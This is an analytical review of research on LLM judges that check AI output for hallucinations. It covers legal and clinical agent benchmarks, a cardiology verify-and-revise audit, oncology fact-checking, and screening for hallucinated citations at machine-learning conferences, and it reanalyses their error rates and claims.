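The best combination tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. It still hallucinated at least once in 89.0% of runs. The researchers made the 3,414-question benchmark deliberately hard. They kept a closed question only if six other models had each failed it four times, so the 89% doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary legal work.

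An LLM judge checked each run for up to 27 types of error, and its verdicts agreed with those of legal experts 86.9% of the time. With so many types, even rare false alarms can add up. If the judge wrongly flagged each of 27 types 2% of the time, independently, it would report at least one hallucination in 42% of error-free runs. But the best combination had on average about 28% of the possible types of substantive error, so isolated false alarms can't explain the whole result.

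The table compares LawThinker with ReAct. It gives the share of runs with at least one error at each level.

| Model | Substantive, LawThinker | Substantive, ReAct | Process, LawThinker | Process, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 46.2% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.6% | 87.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.1% | 87.7% | 86.0% | 73.9% |
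| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.4% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 82.3% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that LawThinker is best at suppressing process errors but has more substantive ones. The claim about process errors holds only with GPT-5.4. With the other four models, LawThinker had more runs with process errors than ReAct. A compulsory check adds steps to every run, which gives a weaker model more chances to misuse a tool or contradict itself. The rates of substantive errors differ by about three points at most.

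These small differences don't show that checking the law is useless, because ReAct had the same checking tools. The test compares compulsory checks with optional ones. The researchers also removed LawThinker's memory tools, and ReAct could search the web while LawThinker apparently could not.

Among runs in which agents answered the closed questions correctly, an average of 68% contained a substantive error and 37% contained a process error. A judge of legal work therefore needs to see the reasoning and the cited law as well as the answer. A judge of clinical agents may need different information, since Ghafouri found that showing the judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the judge's overall score.

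### The objection that omissions matter more

Every check described so far starts from something the agent wrote or retrieved. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue that the greater danger in clinical tools is information the agent never retrieves.

They argue that a hospital record is often too long for a model to read at once, so the tool first searches for the relevant parts. If the search misses a note about an allergy, the summary may omit the allergy even though every sentence in it is accurate. Links to sources help clinicians check what the summary says, but not find what it leaves out. To catch every omission, a clinician would have to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

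Roberts and colleagues also expect this problem to last longer than hallucinations, because language models are improving faster than search engines. They note that a search system from the 1960s won the first round of a 2020 competition to find research on COVID-19. But newer methods were clearly better by the third round, once developers had data to tune them, so the example also shows that search can improve quickly.

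The paper is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much harm omissions cause. Its only new data come from interviews with eight clinicians. All eight raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked. The researchers know of no large study of the question. One reason for the lack of studies is that omissions are hard to count, since someone would have to know everything relevant in a record to calculate the share that a search missed.

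In EviSearch, about a third of the lost accuracy came from fields that both agents had left empty, and about a quarter came from wrong values that both agents and the judge had accepted. Omissions are probably more common in hospital records, which are much longer than a trial report.

### When a judge can start another search

A judge can reduce omissions if its rejection leads to a new search. In LawThinker, when a retrieved article doesn't fit the case, the judge can rewrite the query and the agent can search again. Yang and colleagues tested removing the whole judge but not this step alone, so the number of missing laws the step recovers is unknown.

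EviSearch instead makes the agent justify an empty field. Before the Reconciliation Agent can record that a trial report doesn't give a value, it has to list the pages it read and what they contain. The losses in empty fields show that this requirement doesn't catch every omission.

Both methods depend on the judge detecting missing information, which is easier if it has a list of what the output should contain. EviSearch has 133 named fields, so an empty one is obvious, but a free-text summary has no fields to show what is missing. Suppose a summary lists two of a patient's three heart drugs, and the third appears only in a note that the search missed. A judge that checks the summary against the retrieved notes will find support for both listed drugs and accept it. Even a checklist with the entry "heart drugs" wouldn't help, because the summary already has something under that heading.

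### What no judge can restore

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) measured how much of the necessary evidence an agent found. Their pilot used five general-knowledge questions, each requiring a chain of four facts. For each question, the agent could search 20 paragraphs, about four of which it needed. On average it found 67% of the needed paragraphs, and it found all of them in only 25% of runs. It missed paragraphs partly because it typed whole sentences into a keyword search tool.

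If each needed paragraph supports one finding, an agent that reports only what it has read can return at most 67 of every 100 findings. A perfect judge would remove every error and keep all 67. The judge in the report's first worked example, which rejects 5% of correct findings, would keep about 64. Its retained recall would be 95%, but that figure excludes the 33 findings the agent never made. Better search queries could recover some of them, since the tool could retrieve all 20 paragraphs.

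This limit applies to supported findings more than to correct answers. A version of the agent with checks written in code gave the correct answer in eight of ten runs but found all the evidence in only two. In the other correct runs, it must have filled the gaps by inference, from memory or by luck. The ten runs were five questions each asked twice, with identical results, and the model had only 8 billion parameters.

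The versions without checks answered none of the questions because they kept searching until they hit a limit. The checked versions did much better, but they also had a rule that blocked repeated searches, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this rule alone might explain the difference.

In one run, later searches built on a false accept. The question asked for the son of the navigator who explored the east coast of a certain continent for England, and the correct answer was Sebastian Cabot. A version of the agent that planned its steps in advance correctly found the first fact, a birthplace in Mexico, but then picked the wrong navigator. The check accepted this name because it was a person's name and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. The next search started from the wrong person and led to James Cook, and the agent never reached an answer. Afoud and Wu propose, but have not yet built, another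 check to test whether each result fits the next step.

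## A claim-by-claim audit of a judge on cardiology guidelines

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) reviewed by hand every claim that a judge rejected at its first check. Evaluations of checking pipelines often count all rejected claims as caught errors. A clinician also reviewed a sample of the claims the judge accepted.

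The source material was four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. Of the 160 questions, 100 describe a patient from a published case report and 60 ask for facts. A Qwen model drafted the questions so that the OpenAI models in the pipeline would not be answering questions written by another OpenAI model. A practising internist approved all 160 and corrected 40.

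### Five stages, followed with one claim

The pipeline uses a design that researchers call verify-and-revise, in which a generator rewrites its answer after a judge objects. It has five stages, shown here with a claim about atrial high-rate episodes, which are bursts of rapid beating in the upper chambers of the heart:

1. GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory in six or seven sentences. The prompt asks for specific thresholds and forbids hedging. In two answers, the model put the threshold for an episode at 175 beats per minute or more. The guideline says 170.
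2. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, splits the answer into atomic claims and labels each one as a guideline fact or a statement about the patient. The threshold is a guideline fact. A guideline can't confirm a patient's details, so claims about the patient pass without a check.
3. A search finds the five guideline passages most similar to the claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as the judge, reads the claim with the passages and marks it supported, refuted or unverifiable. It marked the threshold of 175 as supported.
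5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix any refuted claims, using the judge's one-sentence reasons. The pipeline then splits and checks the new answer, with up to three rounds of correction.

The "supported" verdict on the threshold was wrong whichever passages the judge read. A passage giving 170 would have contradicted the claim, and without one the right verdict was "unverifiable". Claims with either of these two verdicts stay in the answer without a rewrite.

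Masimov and colleagues ran the pipeline with four search set-ups, three times each, which produced 1,920 final answers.

### What the 606 flags contained

The judge refuted 606 claims at the first check. Many were repeats across runs or set-ups, so the table also counts distinct claims.

| Finding of the review | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: contradicts the guideline text | 284 (47%) | 59 |
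| Judge error: agrees with the guideline text | 235 (39%) | 75 |
| Correct according to an outside source, with nothing in the guideline text against it | 50 (8%) | 18 |
| Version mismatch: follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 |

Most of the true hallucinations were close to what the guideline says. Of the 59 distinct errors, 25 were wrong numbers and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it didn't contain.

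The flag precision of 47% depends on a narrow definition of hallucination. A version mismatch may be an accurate recollection of an older guideline, but a doctor who needs the current advice would call it wrong. A wider definition that covers every claim the retrieved sources don't support would also include claims that only an outside source confirms, and would raise flag precision to 61%.

The labels could also understate the judge's precision. The clinician reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the researchers had provisionally labelled as hallucinations, and she moved three to another category. She didn't review the "judge error" labels in the same way, so real errors among those claims could have gone unnoticed. When asked to repeat the check, GPT-5.4 also refuted 113 of the 235. If all 113 were real errors, flag precision would be 66% even under the narrow definition.

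### Smaller passages and narrower searches

The four set-ups differ in how they divide the guidelines into passages and where they search. The coarse index keeps a whole table of recommendations as one passage, while the fine index makes each recommendation a separate passage. Both divide ordinary prose the same way. A filter can limit the search to the relevant guideline or to the relevant section within it.

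| Search set-up | Flags | True hallucinations | Flag precision | Distinct errors caught, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Fine passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Fine passages, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Fine passages, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Smaller passages produced more correct flags but also more false ones. Limiting the search to the right section increased correct flags and reduced false ones. Masimov and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing passages that match a claim's wording but concern a different clinical situation. With the section filter, 95.1% of runs ended with no refuted claims, compared with 85.2% to 89.5% for the other set-ups.

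Flag precision was only about six points higher with the section filter than with the coarse index, and with some 150 flags in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The filter also had an advantage because the researchers knew which section each question came from. An agent would have to work out the section, and a wrong choice could exclude the passage that contradicts a claim.

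Agreement between set-ups was more informative than the choice of set-up. Of the claims the judge flagged under all four set-ups, 56% were hallucinations, compared with 26% of those it flagged under only one.

### Different errors in different runs

In a single run, the judge caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 known errors, depending on the set-up. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Of the errors caught with each set-up, more than half were caught in only one of the three runs, and about 12% were caught in all three.

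If each run had an independent 41% chance of catching each error, three runs would catch 80%, which matches the observed result for the section filter. Han's model of repeated checks predicts a smaller gain, because one judge tends to miss the same errors each time. The difference arises partly because the list of 59 contains only errors that the judge flagged at least once, so the calculation leaves out errors it can never detect.

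The runs may also have checked different answers. The paper describes the draft in one place as written once per question and in another as written once per run. The researchers needed a matching procedure to recognize the same claim in different runs, which suggests that the text did change. If so, a run may have "missed" an error only because its draft didn't contain it, and the combined results of three runs would be little evidence of how many errors three checks of a single answer would find.

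However, judges do change their verdicts on identical text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions from another task. Repeated trials gave a different verdict 13.9% of the time at temperature 1, which allows random variation in the output, and 7.9% of the time at temperature 0, which is meant to remove it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini and Claude judges at temperature 0 and found variation on 0.13% to 10% of items, depending on the judge, and on about 40% of close calls. Near misses such as 175 instead of 170 may well be close calls for a small judge.

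Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs when recall matters, since one run of one set-up costs less than two cents per question. But extra runs add false flags. Across all twelve combinations of run and set-up, only 59 of the 160 distinct flagged claims (37%) were hallucinations.

### A second judge and a blind review

To test the judge's reliability, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt and passages for all 606 flagged claims and 300 that the first judge had marked as supported. The two judges agreed on 74.2% of these 906 claims, compared with about 48% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.505.

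A second judge can make flags more reliable. GPT-5.4 refuted 234 of the 284 true hallucinations but only 149 of the other 322 flagged claims. If the pipeline acted only when both judges refuted a claim, flag precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but 50 correct flags would be lost.

It is less clear how well a second judge finds errors that the first one accepted. The second judge, GPT-5.4, disputed 11 of the 300 accepted claims. The clinician reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the others without seeing either judge's verdict. She found three errors among the 11 and two among the 89. After weighting the two groups by size, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

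All five were nearly correct. They included the threshold of 175 (which appeared twice), a blood-pressure target that left out 130 mmHg, and a recommendation upgraded from Class IIa to the stronger Class I.

Masimov and colleagues suggest that a second judge could catch most of the remaining errors, since GPT-5.4 had refuted three of the five and marked another as unverifiable. But the clinician reviewed every disputed claim and fewer than a third of the others, so the sample overrepresents errors that GPT-5.4 can detect. With the weighting, GPT-5.4 refuted only about a third of the errors that the first judge had accepted. Reviewing the disputed claims is still an efficient use of a person's time, because they make up less than 4% of accepted claims and more than a quarter of them were wrong.

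### When a rewrite makes a correct claim wrong

A false flag does more damage in this pipeline than in one that sends flags to a person, because the generator rewrites a claim that was already correct. The table shows what happened to the distinct claims after rewriting.

| Outcome | 59 true hallucinations | 75 judge errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a safer statement | 8 | 17 |
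| Wrong because of the rewrite | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted when the rounds ran out | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting corrected 64% of the true hallucinations but introduced real errors into 20% of the correct claims that the judge had wrongly flagged. At these rates, it removes more errors than it creates only if at least 24% of the flags are real. This pipeline met that condition, but flag precision falls as hallucinations become rarer, so the same loop could add more errors than it removes when the generator is more accurate. The calculation also treats weakened claims as harmless, although replacing a correct threshold with a vague statement makes it less useful to a doctor.

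Similar damage occurs in other fields. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, tested three open models on questions about financial reports. They divided each correct answer into the facts it had to contain, then compared the answers before and after the model checked and revised its own draft. If revision recovers a share f of the missing or wrong facts and damages a share d of the correct ones, it helps on average only when the share of missing or wrong facts is at least:

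d / (f + d)

A plain instruction to check and revise the draft recovered 8.1% of the missing or wrong facts but damaged 6.7% of the correct ones, so it would produce a net gain only for drafts in which at least 45% of the required facts were missing or wrong. In one example, a draft had swapped two figures from a table, putting each under the other's heading. The model confirmed that both figures were in the filing but did not correct the swap.

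Guo and colleagues reduced the damage to 2.1% and raised recovery to 14.6% by revising only the drafts that seemed likely to benefit, telling the model which relation to check, and limiting what it could change. The method used 56% more tokens than the plain instruction. A cardiology pipeline could do something similar by letting the generator replace a disputed number but not rewrite the sentences around it. Most errors in the audit were local enough to correct this way.

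### Testing the tenfold reduction

Masimov and colleagues report that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 true hallucinations to 32 final answers with a genuine error (1.7% of the 1,920 final answers). However, the first figure is a count of claims and the second is a count of answers, some of which contain more than one wrong claim.

The judge still refuted 76 claims in the final answers, of which 27 were correct and 49 were genuine errors. Counting claims both before and after, errors therefore fell from 284 to 49, a factor of 5.8. Corrections had introduced 17 of the 49, which is the paper's figure of 35%. Another three of the 49 were version mismatches, which the researchers count as errors here but did not count among the original 284.

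A larger problem is that both counts include only claims the judge refuted. Errors it accepts are not counted, so if the judge accepted every claim, 0% of answers would contain an error by this measure. The final error rate can therefore be 1.7% even though the judge catches about 40% of the known errors in one run.

If 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, as the blind review suggests, the judge missed about 452 errors at the first check (range 95 to 963). Most of these errors probably reached the final answers, since the 606 flags can have affected at most 606 answers and the pipeline returned at least 1,314 without rewriting them.

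| What the count includes | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that the judge refuted | 284 | 49 | 5.8-fold |
| Also the estimated errors that it accepted | 736 | 501 | 1.5-fold |

The second row assumes that rewriting left the accepted errors unchanged. The reduction would be 1.2-fold at one end of the confidence interval and 2.6-fold at the other. There would be about one wrong claim for every four final answers, whereas the headline figure is one faulty answer in 60.

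Even this estimate may leave out some errors. Rewriting made 44 flagged claims wrong, but only 17 of them were among the claims still refuted at the end. The judge apparently accepted most of the others. The blind review also sampled only claims marked as supported, so it doesn't measure how many of the unverifiable ones were wrong.

By the same estimates, the judge had a false-accept rate of about 61% at the first check (25% to 77%) and a false-reject rate of about 2%. About 5% of the claims were wrong before the check. Deleting the refuted claims would have raised output precision from 95.1% to 96.8%.

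### A cheap judge and a draft from memory

The researchers conclude that the judge's reliability, rather than the generator's quality, limits the pipeline. They tested only one judge in the full pipeline, chosen partly because it cost about a twentieth as much as the generator. GPT-5.4 would not have refuted about half of the claims the smaller model wrongly rejected, so a stronger judge would probably cause less damage through rewriting.

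OpenAI made all the models that wrote or checked answers, and GPT-5.4 checked its own drafts as the second judge. Shared errors could therefore explain some of its agreement with the first judge on accepted claims.

The test is less like agentic retrieval because the generator had no sources. Masimov and colleagues withheld the guidelines from GPT-5.4 so that errors would occur naturally. An agent that reads the guideline before answering should make fewer mistakes from memory, but it can misread a table or apply a passage to the wrong patient.

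The estimate of accepted errors relies on one clinician's review of a small sample. If she had found one more error among the 89 randomly chosen claims, the estimate would have risen from 452 to about 606. A second clinician might also have judged some borderline claims differently, such as those that describe a patient group slightly too broadly.

### An oncology pipeline that reads first

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study in which GPT-4o drafted answers from retrieved medical guidelines, split them into atomic facts and ran a new search for each fact. The same model then judged each fact true or false and rewrote the false ones, with up to three rounds of correction.

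People checked the verdicts on all 215 questions, including the facts the judge had accepted. This measures false accepts more directly than the cardiology audit, which estimated them from 100 claims.

| Questions | False-accept rate | Flag precision | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the prompts | 22% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 53% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
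| 40 real cases from a tumour board | 54% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 48% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

Cases from tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan a patient's treatment, were the hardest and gained the most from checking. Across all four sets, the pipeline improved about 41 answers and made nine worse.

On the three sets not used for tuning, the judge accepted about half of the errors, within the range estimated for the cardiology judge, but its flags were correct much more often. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but Vladika and colleagues also counted missing information and lack of context as errors, so a flag could be correct for more reasons. Their judge could also use the question as evidence for statements about the patient.

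As the researchers increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from none to four, the share of errors caught on the tuning set rose from 44% to 78%, while flag precision fell from 95% to 61%. They accepted the false flags because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss them.

This mostly worked with GPT-4o. Rewriting falsified none of the wrongly flagged facts on three of the sets and 17% of them on the tumour-board cases, compared with 20% in the cardiology audit. Other models did worse on the tuning questions. Llama 3 70B falsified half of the facts it had wrongly flagged, and OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama trained for medicine, made 10% of answers worse and improved only 4%. The percentages for falsified facts are based on few cases, because these judges wrongly flagged only 1% to 3% of facts.

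The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% in the study's abstract comes from MedGemma 27B on the tuning questions. The main pipeline with GPT-4o detected between 0% and 50% of hallucinations. At most 2% of the facts in any set were hallucinated, so one or two cases could change these rates considerably.

The tumour-board results also changed before publication. The preprint, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025), reported 80 cases, with 40% of answers improved and 6% made worse. The published version has 40 cases but the same total of 519 facts, and its flag precision is 85%, down from 97% in the preprint. Both versions report a gain, but its size is less certain than the percentages suggest.

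Vladika and colleagues also compared their method with Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer without checking each fact against a source. On AMEGA, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria from medical guidelines, GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from Self-Refine and 1.1 from fact-checking. Smaller models tended to benefit more from fact-checking. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, gained 4.4 points from it and 0.8 from Self-Refine. GPT-4o also scored the answers, and an answer can meet more criteria by becoming more complete, so these gains don't measure how many false statements either method removed. Fact-checking used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

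## Reports from systems in use

Masimov and colleagues could recheck every claim that their cardiology judge rejected. Organisations that use automated checks in practice rarely publish enough for anyone to do the same. The most detailed public accounts come from academic conferences that screen papers for hallucinated references. These checks test only whether a reference matches a real work, not whether that work supports the claim it is cited for.

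### The audit of NeurIPS 2025

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has at least three reviewers assess each submission. After the 2025 conference, GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 hallucinated citations that the reviewers had missed. The number of affected papers is 51 in the text but 53 in the table heading and in Fortune (2026); both are about 1% of the papers scanned.

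GPTZero's AI agent searches online for each citation and flags any that it can't find. A person then decides whether an AI probably invented a flagged citation, since many archival and unpublished works have no online record. The company counts invented authors, titles and identifiers as hallucinations, along with blends of several real sources. It doesn't count spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a person might make.

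Some of the listed cases are almost certainly hallucinations, such as a reference whose author is "Firstname Lastname and Others". Whether other cases count depends on the definition of a hallucination. One citation has the title of a real paper but omits two of its authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. This wouldn't count as a hallucination under ICML's rule because a reader can still find the paper by its title. In another case, the researchers who had cited a false reference said that something had gone wrong when they generated it, and they supplied the real paper they had meant to cite. Deleting that reference would have removed the error but left the claim without its source.

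GPTZero claims to catch 99 of every 100 flawed citations, which would be a false-accept rate of 1%. It says its "false positive rate", here the share of valid citations flagged, is higher, but gives no figure. Even if that rate were only 1%, and the papers averaged 50 references each, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 2,400 of roughly 242,000 references. If 300 references were hallucinated, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

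The company sells the tool, and its own staff confirmed the errors. Each listed case comes with an explanation of what doesn't match, so readers can check it. The list isn't enough to check the 99% claim, because that requires knowing which errors the tool missed.

A separate audit, *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), reports that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two likely hallucinated references. This is about five times GPTZero's rate, even though the count excludes papers with only one such reference and ignores errors in the venue or year. Its checker looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for those it can't match.

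The two counts aren't directly comparable. GPTZero says it found hundreds of hallucinated citations but lists only 100, so its count is a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues count likely cases, which may include some valid references.

### Screening at ICLR and ACL

The machine-learning conference ICLR received 19,525 submissions for 2026 and checked their references before making its decisions. ICLR (2026) describes the procedure in a retrospective by the organisers:

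1. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and a web search.
2. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, checked the flagged references.
3. The program chairs, who run the selection, checked all the flagged references again. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flag.
4. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and offered an appeal channel for mistakes.

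The organisers report a "significant false positive rate" but give no number. In their example, a submission cited a foreign paper with its title translated into English, so the software flagged a real reference. The organisers also don't say how many papers were flagged or rejected because of their references. They rejected 779 submissions for rule violations of all kinds, so rejections for hallucinated references make up at most 4.0% of submissions. Authors withdrew another 5,042, some of which may have had the same problem.

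Before the screening ended, GPTZero had scanned 300 of the ICLR submissions and published 50 confirmed hallucinations. If each came from a different paper, 17% of the scanned papers were affected. At that rate, about 3,300 papers would be affected across the conference, but GPTZero expected to find only hundreds, so the 300 papers were probably not a representative sample.

The 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ran its automated check much later, on the final versions of accepted papers. The program chairs link the timing to anonymity rules, which no longer applied once the papers were about to be published. Reviewers had already found many non-existent references, and the organisers had rejected those submissions. The automated check found non-existent references in more than 100 accepted papers, which the chairs rejected after people confirmed the errors.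 ACL later decided that the authors must use the normal resubmission process.

| | NeurIPS audit | ICLR screening | ACL screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors | 100 citations in 51 or 53 papers | No separate count | More than 100 papers |
| Who confirmed them | GPTZero's staff | Area chairs and program chairs | Program chairs and senior area chairs |
| Number of false flags | Not given | Not given | Not given |
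| Sample of unflagged references | None described | None described | None described |

ACL comes closest to providing a baseline, because its papers had already passed ordinary peer review. The automated check and the human review together found errors that peer review had missed in more than 100 papers. Peer review probably removes some affected papers, because *HalluCitation Matters* found that suspected hallucinated references were more common among preprints submitted to ACL's reviewing system than among accepted papers. But reviewers may have rejected many of those submissions for other weaknesses.

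Neither ICLR nor ACL says whether its software uses a language model. Their experience is therefore better evidence for automated flagging followed by human review than for LLM judges in particular. Human review matters because an author could lose a publication over a false flag that nobody caught.

ICLR also ran two LLM-text detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and alerted area chairs only when both classed a review as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs treated the alert as one sign of a poor review, not as proof.

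### How many flags are real

Some research audits include counts that the conferences leave out. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education papers and started with 464 candidate references, of which the researchers confirmed 30 (6.5%) as hallucinated after manual checks. These appeared in 14 papers. The researchers were deliberately conservative, so they may have excluded some hallucinated references. At SIGCSE TS, the largest computing education conference in the study, the number of confirmed hallucinated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

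*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) explains where many false flags come from. Its automated pipeline looked up 5,514 citations from survey papers about AI in two databases and flagged 939 of them. A formula based largely on text similarity then sorted the flags:

| Likely cause | Share of the 939 flags |
|---|---|
| Error in extracting or reading the reference | 78.5% |
| DOI that leads nowhere | 16.4% |
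| No similar record in the databases | 5.1% |

The last group contains about 48 citations, or 0.9% of those checked. Some may be real works that the two databases don't cover. In the worst case, the pipeline flagged 58.8% of one paper's citations, and anyone who trusted the raw flags would have suspected widespread fabrication. A research agent can avoid many of the extraction errors by saving each source's title, authors and URL when it opens the page, instead of extracting them later from formatted text.

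Flags are more reliable where hallucinations are common. GPTZero found 19 hallucinations among the 141 citations in a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, a base rate of 13%. Submissions to some journals may also have a high base rate. An editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. That is a share of papers, so the share of individual references that were fake would be lower.

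Few audits look for errors among the references that a checker accepts. *GhostCite* (2026) is an exception. It scanned 56,381 papers from security and AI conferences with software that flagged citations without a close match to a known record. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month reviewing every flag. The study also checked 400 citations that the software had accepted and found no errors.

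This is better evidence than the conferences provide, but 400 citations are too few to establish a low false-accept rate. With no errors in 400, the error rate among accepted citations could still be as high as 0.75% (the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit). Russinovich and colleagues found that hallucinated references usually make up less than 1% of the total, so an error rate that high could mean the software missed many of them. For example, if 0.3% of citations were hallucinated and the software missed half, a sample of 400 would still contain no errors 55% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 accepted citations without an error.

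Russinovich and colleagues put the software cost of one large scan at about $0.04 per paper. At that rate, scanning all of ICLR's submissions would cost roughly $780. Most of the total expense is the time people spend on flags, so reducing false flags saves more than using a cheaper model.

### RepoChat and the documents on radioactive waste

Fewer reports describe judges that check answers before a user reads them. One concerns RepoChat, which answers questions using documents from Nagra, the Swiss organisation responsible for disposing of radioactive waste. In the master's thesis *Agentic Verification of Large Language Model Output*, Meier (2025) added a reviewer agent and a reviser agent to improve RepoChat's answers. The work addressed unsupported statements, summaries that left out too much and failures to retrieve the right documents.

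The two agents reduced unsupported claims and made the answers more complete, but Meier calls the improvements "marginal". Results also varied, which makes a small gain hard to distinguish from chance. A third agent rated the retrieved passages and separated the relevant ones from the less relevant ones.

The thesis abstract gives no error rates and doesn't identify who labelled the errors. Without a baseline error rate, a marginal gain could mean that the reviewer missed most errors or that there were few to find. If 95% of the original statements were correct, even a perfect judge could raise precision by at most five percentage points. The abstract also doesn't report how many correct statements the agents removed or changed. The answers became more complete overall, so any such losses were probably smaller than the additions.

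Meier tested the agents in a research project, so the results don't show how the agents would perform in daily use at Nagra. The results are still useful because developers have less reason to publicize a checking step that barely helps.

### Managers who check one AI with another

Many people also use a second AI tool as an informal judge. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026), an article on the technology site ITPro, reports a survey by the market-research company GWI of UK business leaders, 36% of whom said they checked AI output with a different AI tool. Only 29% verified output most of the time, and 31% did so occasionally.

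Fifty-six percent of respondents had relied on AI output for a major decision and later found that it was wrong or misleading. The reported consequences included customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%), though the article describes the 26% as "more than half", evidently by mistake. It is also unclear whether these two percentages refer to all respondents or only to those who had made such a decision.

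GWI published its own research, and the article gives no sample size, so the precision of the figures is unclear. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error on the 36% would be about nine percentage points, compared with three points for 1,000.

The survey can't show whether a second AI tool prevents bad decisions. The 56% combines managers who use one with managers who don't, and it includes only the errors they discovered. The survey also can't measure false rejects, since managers may never learn that a finding they dropped was correct. Two tools from different companies may run on the same underlying model, in which case the model is checking its own output without the manager knowing.

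Another survey suggests that checking of any kind is uncommon among ordinary employees. According to TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, Censuswide surveyed 2,000 UK workers for O'Reilly. Only 24% verified an AI-generated answer before acting on it, and 39% had acted on one that was inaccurate or unsuitable. These figures also rely on what people remember and are willing to admit, and O'Reilly sells workplace training, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that workers need more of it.
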